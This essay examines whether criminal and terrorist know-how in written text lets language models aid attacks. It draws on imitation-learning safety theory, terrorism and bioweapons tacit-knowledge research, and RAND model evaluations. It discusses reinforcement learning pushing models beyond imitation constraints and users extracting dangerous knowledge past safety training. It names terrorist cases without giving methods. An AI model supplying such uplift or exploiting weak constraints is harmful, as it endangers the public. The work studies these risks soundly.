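# How Much Criminal and Terrorist Know-How Is in Written Text, and Whether AI Models Learn It

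## The claim that dangerous people are too rare in text to matter

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. A developer first trains one on a training corpus, an enormous body of writing, such as news reports, novels, textbooks and forum posts, that people produced for other purposes. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that the author actually wrote slightly more probable next time. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any passage roughly as a person would.

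Some people argue that an AI system that learns only to copy humans is reassuring because it can do no more than humans can. Critics answer that the worst humans are already dangerous enough. Defenders reply that few of the people who wrote the training text are that dangerous, and that those few seldom write down how they work. Whether that reply is right depends on facts about criminals and terrorists as well as about machine learning.

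### Prediction as imitation

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce the behaviour of a demonstrator, as when a self-driving car copies a driver's steering. For a language model, every author in the corpus is a demonstrator and every next word is an action. Training reduces the total error, which is the sum, over every word in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. This sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often the authors would choose each word. If seven authors in ten would end a sentence with "coffee" and three with "tea", the ideal model gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Giving any probability to a word that no author would have chosen adds to the error, even if that word is cleverer.

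Training of this kind therefore pushes a model towards human performance but not beyond it. This is the basis of the human-level ceiling, the claim that an imitation learner cannot do more than the people it imitates.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind apply the idea to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should not make that mistake. They extend the point to fiction. A model might well continue a story in which a superintelligent machine conquers the world, but the human author it imitates does not know how to do that, so the story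 would describe the conquest without giving a working plan.

Even on its own terms, the ceiling is incomplete. It limits how good a single piece of work can be, but does little to limit quantity. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an earlier forum post in favour of imitation, listed as an advantage that developers could run very large numbers of imitators at much faster than human speed. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, also worried that a model might learn to plan as people do without learning that they plan over limited periods and towards limited goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human planning looks nothing like unlimited planning. This answer seems reasonable for a system whose only task is prediction.

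### The worst-human objection

A model that can imitate many kinds of people can presumably imitate bad ones, so critics argue that the limit on how dangerous it can be is set by the most dangerous human, not the typical one. Cohen and Hutter's case is much stronger for extinction than for mass murder, because no demonstrator has ever caused extinction and nobody knows how to. Individuals and small groups have killed on a large scale without any help from AI, so a model that helped to plan a massacre would still be imitating human behaviour accurately.

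Cohen and Hutter do not discuss violent or criminal demonstrators. Their closest remark is that very few humans would accept extinction, which is a claim about how common a motive is. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on their essay, a reader named Matthew agreed with their conclusion but criticized their reasoning. He wrote that humans have never seized total control because none of them had the ability, so history provides no data on what a person would do with such power. He thought imitators were probably safe because they would be weak, but he warned against relying on that weakness in the long run.

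Another participant replied that few people would want that much power. Someone who received $10 million would have little reason to take risks for $10 trillion, and power loses much of its appeal when nobody is left to offer praise. But Matthew said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it.

Both sides were guessing, but their exchange shows that how rare a bad motive is depends on the motive. A wish for human extinction is surely very uncommon, while a willingness to grab wealth at other people's expense may not be. The desire to kill many strangers is probably much closer in rarity to the wish for extinction, so the defenders' reply is worth taking seriously.

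### Three claims inside the reply

The reply sounds like a single observation about rarity, but it contains three separate claims:

- **Intent:** few authors in the corpus want to kill large numbers of people.
- **Method:** those few seldom write down methods that work.
- **Learning:** a model does not learn rare material well enough for anyone to use it.

Intent and method need separate treatment because a person can have one without the other. The owner of an out-of-tune piano may badly want to tune it but have no idea how, while a professional tuner who could do the job in an afternoon may have no interest in that particular piano. The tuner has operational knowledge, which is the knowledge needed to carry out an act successfully in real conditions. Tuning the piano requires both intent and operational knowledge, but they can come from different people.

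The piano also shows why a written method may fall short. A manual can list the strings and their target pitches. This is explicit knowledge, which people have put into words, formulas or diagrams. The ear for the moment when two strings agree, and the feel for how far a pin will slip back, come from practice. Such skill is tacit knowledge: people gain it by doing the work or by working beside others, and never fully put it into words. (Michael Kenney, a political scientist who studies traffickers and terrorists, draws a similar line between techne and mētis.)

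Effective malicious competence, the ability to carry out a seriously harmful plan successfully, likewise requires both intent and operational knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that one author in 100,000 has murderous intent, that one in 1,000 knows a workable method, and that the two are unrelated. Then only one author in 100 million has both. That rarity would be reassuring if the danger were a model that spontaneously behaved like one of those authors. It is much less reassuring when the user already has a plan, because the user supplies the intent and needs only the knowledge. Misuse therefore remains possible even if murderous intent is as rare in text as claimed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper on the website of the AI safety organisation LawZero, mentions this kind of misuse, in which a malicious user obtains dangerous knowledge despite a model's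 safety training. A user may also be able to steer a model towards the style of an unusual author.

The claim about method has a different weakness because it covers only what offenders write. Scientists, engineers and soldiers also know dangerous things, and some of what they write for lawful readers may help an unlawful one. The corpus could still contain much technique even if no murderer in it described any. However, if the decisive part of a skill is tacit, even offenders who wrote freely about their methods would leave it out.

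Defenders of the claim have a real argument about learning, because training reduces a model's total error over all its text. A passage that occurs once among a trillion words contributes almost nothing to that total, so training puts little pressure on the model to fit it. Some pressure remains, however, and a rare passage may share most of its content with common ones, in which case the model has already learned most of what it needs. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a rare passage a model learns, and the answer could differ between a striking sentence and a long procedure in which every step has to be right.

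The consequences also differ depending on which of the three claims is false. If only the claim about intent is false, a model may produce threats and violent fantasies without any competent plan behind them. If only the claim about method is false, the corpus contains usable instructions but the model does not absorb them. If only the claim about learning is false, the model absorbs rare texts well, but they hold little of practical value. The model's usefulness to a malicious user therefore depends on whether somebody wrote the method down and whether the model learned it.

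### What a cautious imitator can guarantee

A mathematical result supports part of the reply. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that acts only when it has good evidence that its demonstrator might act the same way. They proved that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

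The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and raises or lowers each one's weight according to how well it predicts the demonstrator's choices. At every step, the imitator keeps the candidates with the most weight and takes the lowest probability any of them gives for each possible action. When the candidates' predictions differ, these lowest values add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator defers to the demonstrator. The demonstrator's choice then provides new evidence. As the candidates' predictions converge, the imitator defers less often.

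Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The list of candidates must include a correct model of the demonstrator.
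- The demonstrator must remain available to answer queries.
- The designer must choose a suitable value for a setting that controls how many candidates the imitator takes seriously.
- The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Cohen and colleagues admit that the assumption about the list is unrealistic in many contexts and that they have no general advice on the setting. An ordinary language model does not meet these conditions either, since it learns from a fixed corpus and cannot ask the people who wrote it when it is unsure what they would write.

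The guarantee is also numerically weak. The upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls only logarithmically as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. With the settings of the restaurant example, that limit is below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point (calculated from the published formula). The imitator did far better in the runs, as systems often do against worst-case bounds. Still, the theorem is better evidence that caution works in principle than that any particular system has a known margin of safety.

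Even so, it lends some support to the claim about intent. If demonstrators almost never set out to kill, a cautious imitator of them will rarely do so either. This depends on who the demonstrators are. In a forum comment about a related design in which a human mentor guides an agent, Cohen accepted that if the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would do the same. He added that the mentor only has to act safely, without having to know what is safe. *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a carefully chosen group of happy people in a house with a computer, earnestly trying to follow instructions. Nobody selected the people whose writing makes up a web-scale corpus in this way.

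The theorem gives much less support to the claim about method, because it concerns what demonstrators do, not what they know. For the proof, a chemist who could make a poison but never would is as good a demonstrator as someone who doesn't know how. But a faithful imitation of the chemist may well include the chemist's knowledge. The proof also doesn't help if the chemist would readily answer a technical question from a stranger who is planning a murder. The harmful outcome would then not be unlikely even with the demonstrator, so there is no low probability for the theorem to preserve.

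### Models that do more than imitate

Strictly, all of this applies only to pure imitators, which current frontier models are not. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. It can gain skills this way that were not in any text it learned from. Cohen and Hutter also distinguish imitators from reinforcement learning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible, and they regard such agents as a serious danger when the agents plan over the long term.

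Developers do usually tie the later training back to the imitator, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's behaviour drifts too far from that of the original text predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with this kind of penalty, and shows that it can constrain them less than it appears to. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that keeps many hypotheses open cannot rule out actions that its demonstrators would in fact never take, so it gives them some small probability. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions much more likely while incurring little penalty. In the paper's theorem, this holds however safe the demonstrators were, and more training data helps only extremely slowly.

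Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. Reinforcement learning did exploit the predictor's reluctance to rule out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic, and consider today's systems too weak to show the full failure that the theory predicts. The experiment did not involve weapons or crime, so it does not directly measure dangerous knowledge. But it counts against the assumption that behaviour which is rare in human text must stay rare once a developer starts rewarding the model for results.

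## The case that criminal and terrorist skill comes from practice, not from text

The claim about method is strongest if the decisive part of an offender's skill is tacit, meaning that it comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A language model could then learn everything a bomb-maker or a burglar wrote about his work and still be unable to teach anyone to do it. The scholars who developed this argument studied terrorists, weapons laboratories and prisoners, most of them before chatbots existed.

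### Techne and mētis in Britain and Spain

Michael Kenney, the political scientist who contrasts techne with mētis, spent five months of 2007 in Britain and Spain studying how terrorists learn their skills. He interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in mainland Spain and Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the Moroccan coast. The interviewees included former Guantánamo Bay detainees, members of the radical British group al-Muhajiroun, and British, Spanish and American police and intelligence officers. He also read court documents from terrorism cases.

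Kenney (2008), in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, used techne to mean general technical knowledge that breaks down into small, explicit steps, like a cooking recipe. A manual or an instructor can teach it, and it applies equally well in Madrid and Waziristan. Mētis is practical skill that people acquire by doing something repeatedly in a particular place, and it may not work elsewhere. Because mētis also includes improvisation and cunning, Kenney preferred this pair to the more usual contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge, which deals only with whether people can write something down and pass it on.

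Kenney's simplest example is shooting. An instructor can explain a pistol in a classroom, but a former counter-terrorism official told him that "you still have to go to the range". A former London police official compared bomb-making to assembling furniture from instructions, which is much harder the first time.

A shorter account of the fieldwork, the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), compares two groups of attackers. In 2007 a group of medical doctors attempted car bombings in London and Glasgow. They clearly meant to kill, but they had no experience of building explosive devices, and the bombings failed. Two years earlier, four men whom Kenney describes as petty criminals had attacked London's underground trains and a bus, and 56 people died, including the bombers. Kenney concluded that a good education does not make a good terrorist.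 However, two of the 2005 bombers had received some training in Pakistan. The comparison therefore shows that general education is no substitute for specific preparation, but it can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of good instruction.

Kenney's other cases concern local knowledge. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California and made little progress in English or flight training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years, spoke English and already knew how to live in the West. The London bombers had grown up in Britain. An experienced al-Qaeda operative who reportedly met two of them in Pakistan saw that their citizenship and their English made them ideal for an attack there.

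Some of the plotters behind the 2004 Madrid commuter train bombings, which killed more than 190 people, had experience in the drug trade. Jamal Ahmidan, one of the coordinators, was a veteran smuggler of hashish and Ecstasy. Another drug dealer put him in touch with a former miner who had also trafficked hashish and who gave the group access to explosives. Kenney treats this criminal background as a source of mētis because the men relied on contacts and practical knowledge from years of dealing, which a newcomer who had only read about the drug trade would have lacked.

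A plotter who practises with weapons may attract police attention, but one who doesn't stays clumsy and makes mistakes that alert officers can notice. Kenney thought this dilemma had grown sharper after the Madrid and London bombings, as the authorities in both countries watched militants more closely. Suicide attacks also make skill harder to build, because the people who learned most from an operation die in it. The Provisional IRA fought the British authorities for decades and could apply the lessons of one attack to the next, but the Islamist cells that Kenney studied rarely got a second chance. Some militants also saw little need to improve. A former leader of al-Muhajiroun told Kenney that precautions could not change a fate that God had already decided.

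*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) argues that the internet spreads a good deal of techne but is a poor source of operational knowledge, and that this is probably one reason al-Qaeda had not made better use of the internet for training. If people could not get mētis from reading web pages, a model trained on the same pages would seem to have none to pass on.

### Weapons programmes that had the documents

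Researchers studying weapons of mass destruction had taken up the argument about practice earlier, through the history of the atomic bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how nuclear weapons developed and spread and what their designers remembered of the work. They concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would become "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Later engineers could not simply copy the old designs and would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

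In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American laboratory set up to design the first atomic bomb, because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. But Los Alamos was inventing the bomb, so its difficulties are weak evidence of how hard the work would be for a later group with good documents.

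The Soviet anthrax programme is a closer test because the factory was trying to reproduce an existing weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, describes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it. Scientists from the institute then joined them and filled the gaps in their knowledge, yet adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments. It took five years in all to achieve production, and the result differed from the original weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

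She explains these failures by distinguishing several stores of tacit knowledge:

- **Personal knowledge** belongs to one individual, who builds it up over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so that a scientist may do something essential without noticing. Another person can acquire it only by working alongside the first for a long time, and perhaps neither will realise that anything has passed between them.
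- **Communal knowledge** belongs to a team. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.
- **Organisational knowledge** lies in the habits and structure of an institution, including whether people in different parts of the work learn from one another.

No one person can know all of this, so on her account even an expert who leaves a programme takes only part of what made it work. Written protocols reflect the equipment, conditions and staff of the laboratory that produced them, so another laboratory has to adapt them before they are any use.

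Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same reasoning to AI. She disputes some analysts' claim that a model can overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge by giving step-by-step guidance and helping when something goes wrong, because a user without experience in the field cannot tell when the guidance is mistaken. Even faultless guidance is explicit knowledge, which doesn't give the user the skill to carry it out or adjust it to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. She also objects that most assessments cover only the first stage, the design of a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each of which requires different expertise and can ruin the work done before it.

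Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes a similar case about laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*. She writes that biologists learn their craft much as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. An instruction to handle a sample gently does little to help someone who has never felt how gently. One reader who had done laboratory work replied that her account was slightly exaggerated, since most of the tasks require ordinary coordination and first-year university training. Olvera does not think the barrier is permanent, because she expects automated laboratories to take over more and more of the manual skill that only people have now. At present, though, experts still have to calibrate each automated process individually.

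*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a programme spends. The historical record broadly fits this view. Adalja (2015), reviewing the book in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, notes that an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. One would expect this if tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle, but equally if hardly anyone had tried.

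### Mentors and fellow inmates

Biological and nuclear weapons are extreme cases, and far more is known about how ordinary offenders learn. In 1937 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland argued that professional thieves learn their skills by associating with other thieves. Later researchers have tried to measure how much offenders gain from such associations.

For *Mentors and Criminal Achievement* (2006), Morselli, Tremblay and McCarthy interviewed 268 men in five federal prisons in Quebec, usually for about two hours. They asked about the three years before prison, including criminal contacts and illegal earnings. Of these men, 39% said that a mentor had introduced them to a criminal environment. The mentors were on average 11.4 years older than the men they took on, and tended to appear in late adolescence or early adulthood, when most young offenders are drifting away from crime. Having a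 mentor was indirectly associated with higher illegal earnings and directly associated with smaller losses from crime, such as time in prison.

These are substantial advantages, and they fit the view that crime is a craft learned through apprenticeship. However, most of the men reported no such mentor and had criminal careers anyway. Mentors may also choose young men who are already promising, and a mentor's contacts could raise a man's earnings even if the mentor taught him nothing. These explanations are hard to tell apart using the interviews.

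A study of young offenders in Florida deals better with the problem that people choose their companions. *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2007), a working paper later published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2009), followed 8,216 juveniles after their release from 169 correctional facilities. A facility's population changes constantly as sentences begin and end, so two juveniles in the same place can meet quite different people by arriving at different times. For each juvenile, the economists calculated the share of companions who had committed a given crime, giving more weight to those who had been there with the juvenile for longer. They then checked whether the juvenile faced a new charge for that crime within a year of release.

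Among juveniles with a burglary on their record, 13.6% were charged with burglary again. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to other burglars raised this to 16.6%. Bayer and colleagues found similar effects for petty larceny, drug offences, aggravated assault and serious sex offences. But they found no evidence that exposure to people who had committed a particular crime made a difference for juveniles with no history of that crime.

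Bayer and colleagues could not identify the reason for this pattern. Companions may pass on knowledge that makes a familiar crime pay better, but they may also encourage an addiction or provide useful contacts. If knowledge is a large part of the reason, good advice from an AI model would do little for a complete novice and more for someone with some experience, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experts can make better use of a model's suggestions. The people to worry about would then be the partly skilled. Neither the Quebec study nor the Florida study compared human teaching with reading, so they are much better evidence that teachers matter than that text does not matter.

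### The people whom researchers can study

Much of this evidence comes from offenders who were caught or died in the act. A juvenile who learned in custody how to avoid arrest would appear in the Florida data as someone who had stopped offending, and Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that their method understates this kind of learning. Everyone in the Quebec sample was a prisoner. Failed terrorist plots lead to trials and press reports, while a capable group that gave up or was never found may leave no record.

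Kenney deliberately included successful attacks to avoid studying only failures. He found basic mistakes in those as well, including in the September 11 attacks. This is a reasonable safeguard for bombings, since a mass killing is hard to hide even when the killer escapes. It is a weaker safeguard for covert weapons work or profitable crime, where the most skilful people may go unnoticed.

His interviews also have limits. Kenney chose people for their expertise, and three main contacts introduced him to many of the others. He says his findings cannot be reliably generalised beyond the people he spoke to. The movement he studied also had very little operational experience in Europe. He quotes figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, that add up to 1,081 failed, foiled and completed attacks in nine European countries in 2006 and 2007. Islamists accounted for five of them. Separatists were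 responsible for almost nine in ten, mostly arson attacks meant to damage property. A study of the IRA would probably have found that terrorists learn more effectively than his interviews suggest.

The five years of trouble at Stepnogorsk may overstate what a small group would have to overcome, because a government usually wants a weapon that it can produce in quantity and rely on for years, whereas a group planning a single attack can settle for much less. However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article that preceded her book, that the same obstacles held back smaller programmes, including South Africa's and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy added to these obstacles, because people in a hidden programme cannot share what they know as freely.

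Aum is a strong example for the view that skill comes from practice, but only up to a point. Olvera recounts that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet harmed nobody when its members sprayed what they believed to be anthrax from a rooftop. But Kenney's report cites Aum as a group that did learn, because its scientists mastered the production of chemical weapons and used them against fellow Japanese. The reader who criticised Olvera's essay blamed the anthrax failure on freakish incompetence and mentioned a more methodical attack in 1984 by followers of the guru Rajneesh in the United States. There are so few groups to compare that one unusual case can change the overall conclusion.

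It is also hard to tell whether a programme failed for lack of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, Michael Aaron Dennis asks how essential such knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons, which also requires specialists, money, nuclear material and institutions able to run a huge construction project. A country short of several of these would probably fail however much tacit knowledge its scientists had.

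Stepnogorsk is more informative because the plant still needed help even though documents and samples were available. But nobody recorded how much the visiting scientists taught by demonstration and how much by explanation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. An AI model that answers questions while someone works is closer to that conversation than a printed protocol is, at least for the part of the skill that people can put into words. We can't tell from the old cases how large that part is, which is why a later laboratory trial with 153 participants is valuable.

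### Skills that many people already have

Much of the mētis in Kenney's terrorism cases is not particularly rare. Hazmi and Mihdhar lacked English and could not manage ordinary life in California, but any long-term resident has those abilities. The London bombers had them from growing up in Britain, and Anders Breivik had them when he attacked his own country, Norway, in 2011. Kenney's evidence is a good explanation of why a veteran of a foreign war may make a poor attacker in a Western city, but it is less relevant to somebody who already lives there. A language model could also give a newcomer a good deal of help with English or renting a flat, because both are common in ordinary writing.

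A terrorist who lives in the country he attacks may lack technical knowledge rather than local knowledge. By Kenney's own account, the London bombers already had local knowledge and gained some technical knowledge (techne) in Pakistan. Five years after the bombings, it was still unclear how they had learned to build working bombs. One British inquiry thought an experienced person had likely advised them, while another concluded that the work did not require great expertise. If their training in Pakistan mattered mainly for its technical content, good written instructions might have replaced some of it.

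Kenney calls the two kinds of knowledge complementary and says that successful bomb-making often requires both. He considers learning from text difficult but possible, and concedes that a small number of attackers, including those behind bombings in Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005, reportedly built their devices from instructions they had found online. It is unclear from published accounts whether these attackers had practised first.

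The officials Kenney interviewed disagreed about how much skill terrorism takes. An American intelligence official told him that people make too much of a secret of it and that it is very easy to kill several people with a gun. A British analyst stressed how difficult it is to build an explosive device and avoid the security forces. Kenney noticed that the officials who called terrorism easy tended to have shootings in mind, while those who called it hard were thinking of bombs. Both kinds of attack were common in a database covering 1998 to 2004, where about half of attacks involved explosives and roughly 30% involved firearms.

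Clumsy attackers can also do enormous harm. One of the Madrid plotters got a speeding ticket on the way back from collecting the explosives, and the group left evidence that led investigators to them within weeks. Those errors helped prevent further attacks but did not stop the train bombings. Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner in December 2001, aroused suspicion before he boarded, but Kenney thinks he came very close to killing some two hundred people.

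Low-skill attacks therefore count against any claim that a lack of practice keeps the public safe. They do not show that language models make matters much worse, because someone who can already get and fire a gun has little to learn from a model. A model's knowledge could matter more for attacks that are too complicated for most people to work out alone but simple enough that good instructions and a few attempts would be enough. We cannot tell from Kenney's interviews and the Soviet records how many attacks are of that kind.

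## The case that enough is written for a model to assemble the rest

One can accept nearly everything Kenney and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found and still think a language model's knowledge is dangerous. Most of the technique in a harmful project may come from lawful writing, in which case it matters little that offenders keep quiet. People may also be able to put much of their supposedly tacit knowledge into words. And because a model learns from so many authors, it might assemble knowledge that no single author had.

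### Offenders who learned from ordinary sources

Anne Stenersen, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, studied how terrorists teach themselves. Her *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’* (2013) includes the case of Dhiren Barot, an al-Qaeda member in Britain who spent months researching an attack. British police later released many of his documents. He may have consulted jihadi training literature, but his main sources appear to have been ordinary public ones.

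Anders Breivik had no training. By his own account, he spent about 200 hours over two weeks reading, then two months on manufacture. Stenersen concludes from such cases that a dedicated person who can absorb and analyse information alone does not need jihadi forums or al-Qaeda's manuals. If she is right, a developer could delete every terrorist manual from the training corpus and still leave most of what Barot relied on.

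A model could also make the research easier. Barot and Breivik had to find the relevant passages among a mass of irrelevant ones and decide which to believe. Stenersen thinks that most hobbyist bomb-makers get stuck earlier, because they don't know where to start. In her view, the main strength of jihadi forums was their interactive teaching rather than their technical content, because the teaching could attract people without the skill or patience to do their own research. The organised part of one forum's 2011 beginners' course lasted about a month and stopped when the man posting the lessons disappeared. Stenersen considers this dependence on one or two unreliable instructors the main weakness of such courses. A language model is available at any hour and can answer the same question repeatedly, so it could plausibly provide the steady instruction that the forums lacked, provided it has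 the knowledge and does not refuse.

Sceptics reply that these are rare successes picked from many failures. Barot produced a plan but no working device, so his case shows that someone can gather information from open sources, but not that he could have used it. Breivik did carry out his attack, but Stenersen stresses how much motivation, patience and intelligence that took. Breivik's figures come from a document he wrote partly to instruct followers, so he had a motive to make the work look manageable. His two months of manufacture were also a kind of practice, although he had no teacher.

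Many more people showed an interest but made no progress. By November 2011 the beginners' course had 19,198 views, but only 58 forum members had posted in it by the time the lessons stopped. Nine of them had posted more than ten comments, and six had submitted answers to the exam. Stenersen also describes a three-man cell in Ohio that downloaded training material but still looked for a human trainer. The one they found was working undercover for the FBI. One of the men wanted to teach new recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for beginners. José Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found online, and his superior told him to attempt something conventional.

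Conway, Parker and Looney report another common objection to online instructional guides for terrorists, which is that much of the information in them is wrong.

Nobody can work out a success rate from these cases. One person may account for several views, and some of the viewers may have been police officers, researchers or merely curious. Breivik's attack shows that someone can learn such things without a teacher, but not how many people could.

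The reason most of them failed matters more. If they lacked persistence, a model would help only by shortening the work, but if they could not find good sources or recognise bad ones, it might make up for that. The Ohio cell seems to have had the second problem, because its members had the material and went looking for someone to explain it.

### Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey (2025) attack the argument from practice most directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, and that this may create a false sense of security. In an earlier version from June 2025, they also said that existing tests overlook how much a model can help people who already have some skill, as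 well as novices.

Much of Brent and McKelvey's case depends on what "tacit" means. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, their RAND paper uses the term for whatever is relevant to a technical project and hard to articulate, so knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They propose breaking this vague category into separate capabilities and asking, for each one, whether a model can give useful guidance in words.

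They call these capabilities "elements of success". As a method of assessment, the idea works roughly as follows:

1. The assessor studies difficult technical projects that people completed without formal training, along with past attempts to write down complicated laboratory work in full.
2. From these the assessor draws up a list of what a person has to get right in any project of that kind, from the first idea to the finished result.
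3. The assessor then holds long conversations with a model and judges whether its guidance on each element is accurate and complete.

An ordinary multiple-choice test could miss much of what this method would detect. A model that knows thousands of isolated facts might still be a poor guide to a project, and failing an obscure factual question doesn't mean a model would be bad at helping someone who is stuck.

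Breivik is Brent and McKelvey's main example of an untrained person who succeeded. Besides following written instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and work out why things had gone wrong. Kenney would call some of this mētis. But Breivik gained it without an apprenticeship and then wrote much of it down, and both facts support Brent and McKelvey. They also say his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses, but this comparison is less convincing because complexity is a poor measure of how much of a skill is tacit. A long, complicated procedure may be easy to write down in full, while a short one may depend on touch.

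Brent and McKelvey tried their approach on Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three models from 2024. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance through a demanding laboratory task relevant to biological weapons, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user. But they did not test the guidance in a laboratory, so they could not say whether a novice who followed it would have succeeded. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the quality of the written guidance is now less in doubt than what a user can do with it.

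Evidence from a harmless field supports the idea that people can put more of their skill into words than they realise. Experts often cannot explain their own decisions, which limits what interviews can reveal. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how a model can instead infer experts' knowledge from the decisions they made in different circumstances and write it out for novices. Doing the same for a crime would require a good record of expert decisions, which offenders rarely leave. The approach also concerns judgement, so it does little for manual skills.

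### Whether words are enough

Critics can object that Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge too narrowly. If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone describes it, then a good description of each element proves that the knowledge was explicit all along, but not that a reader can do the work.

Riding a bicycle is the standard example. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) recounts the view of Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, that physics can in principle explain cycling completely, but people can't compute fast enough to apply the rules while they ride. The paper argues that nobody could write such skills down even in principle, because too many variables act on one another continuously. The disagreement makes little difference to a learner, who can't ride by following written rules on either view.

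Other tacit knowledge belongs to groups. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small, closed circles of experts, which language models cannot currently access. This is close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge. This knowledge limits the argument from lawful text, because a model trained on every published method may not learn which ones specialists privately distrust.

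Developers use the word "tacit" in yet another way, which adds to the confusion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which the company created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders, who would have to track down the relevant papers' authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried a procedure should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. But because the answer options put this knowledge into words, the test measures rare explicit knowledge by Brent and McKelvey's definition. A high score would be worrying because it would mean that a model can supply unpublished know-how, but the test does not measure a user's manual skill.

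Brent and McKelvey are right that the word "tacit" covers too much. It covers both tricks of the trade that nobody bothered to publish, which a model could pass on in a sentence, and a feel for materials that comes only from repetition. An assessment that assumes a model can provide none of it will underestimate the risk, but one that checks only whether a model's guidance is accurate will probably overestimate it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* asks whether AI lowers the barrier or just makes the explicit parts of the work look "deceptively easy". An assessor cannot answer that question by reading a model's replies.

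### A predictor that draws on many authors

The rarity of dangerous authors is most reassuring if a model copies one person at a time.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think this picture is implausible for large models. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model the world that produced the text as well as the author. A prompt is then evidence about that world. For instance, if a prompt announces that a researcher has begun a project, the model can predict a report dated one year later, but to predict it well, the model has to infer what the researcher did in between.

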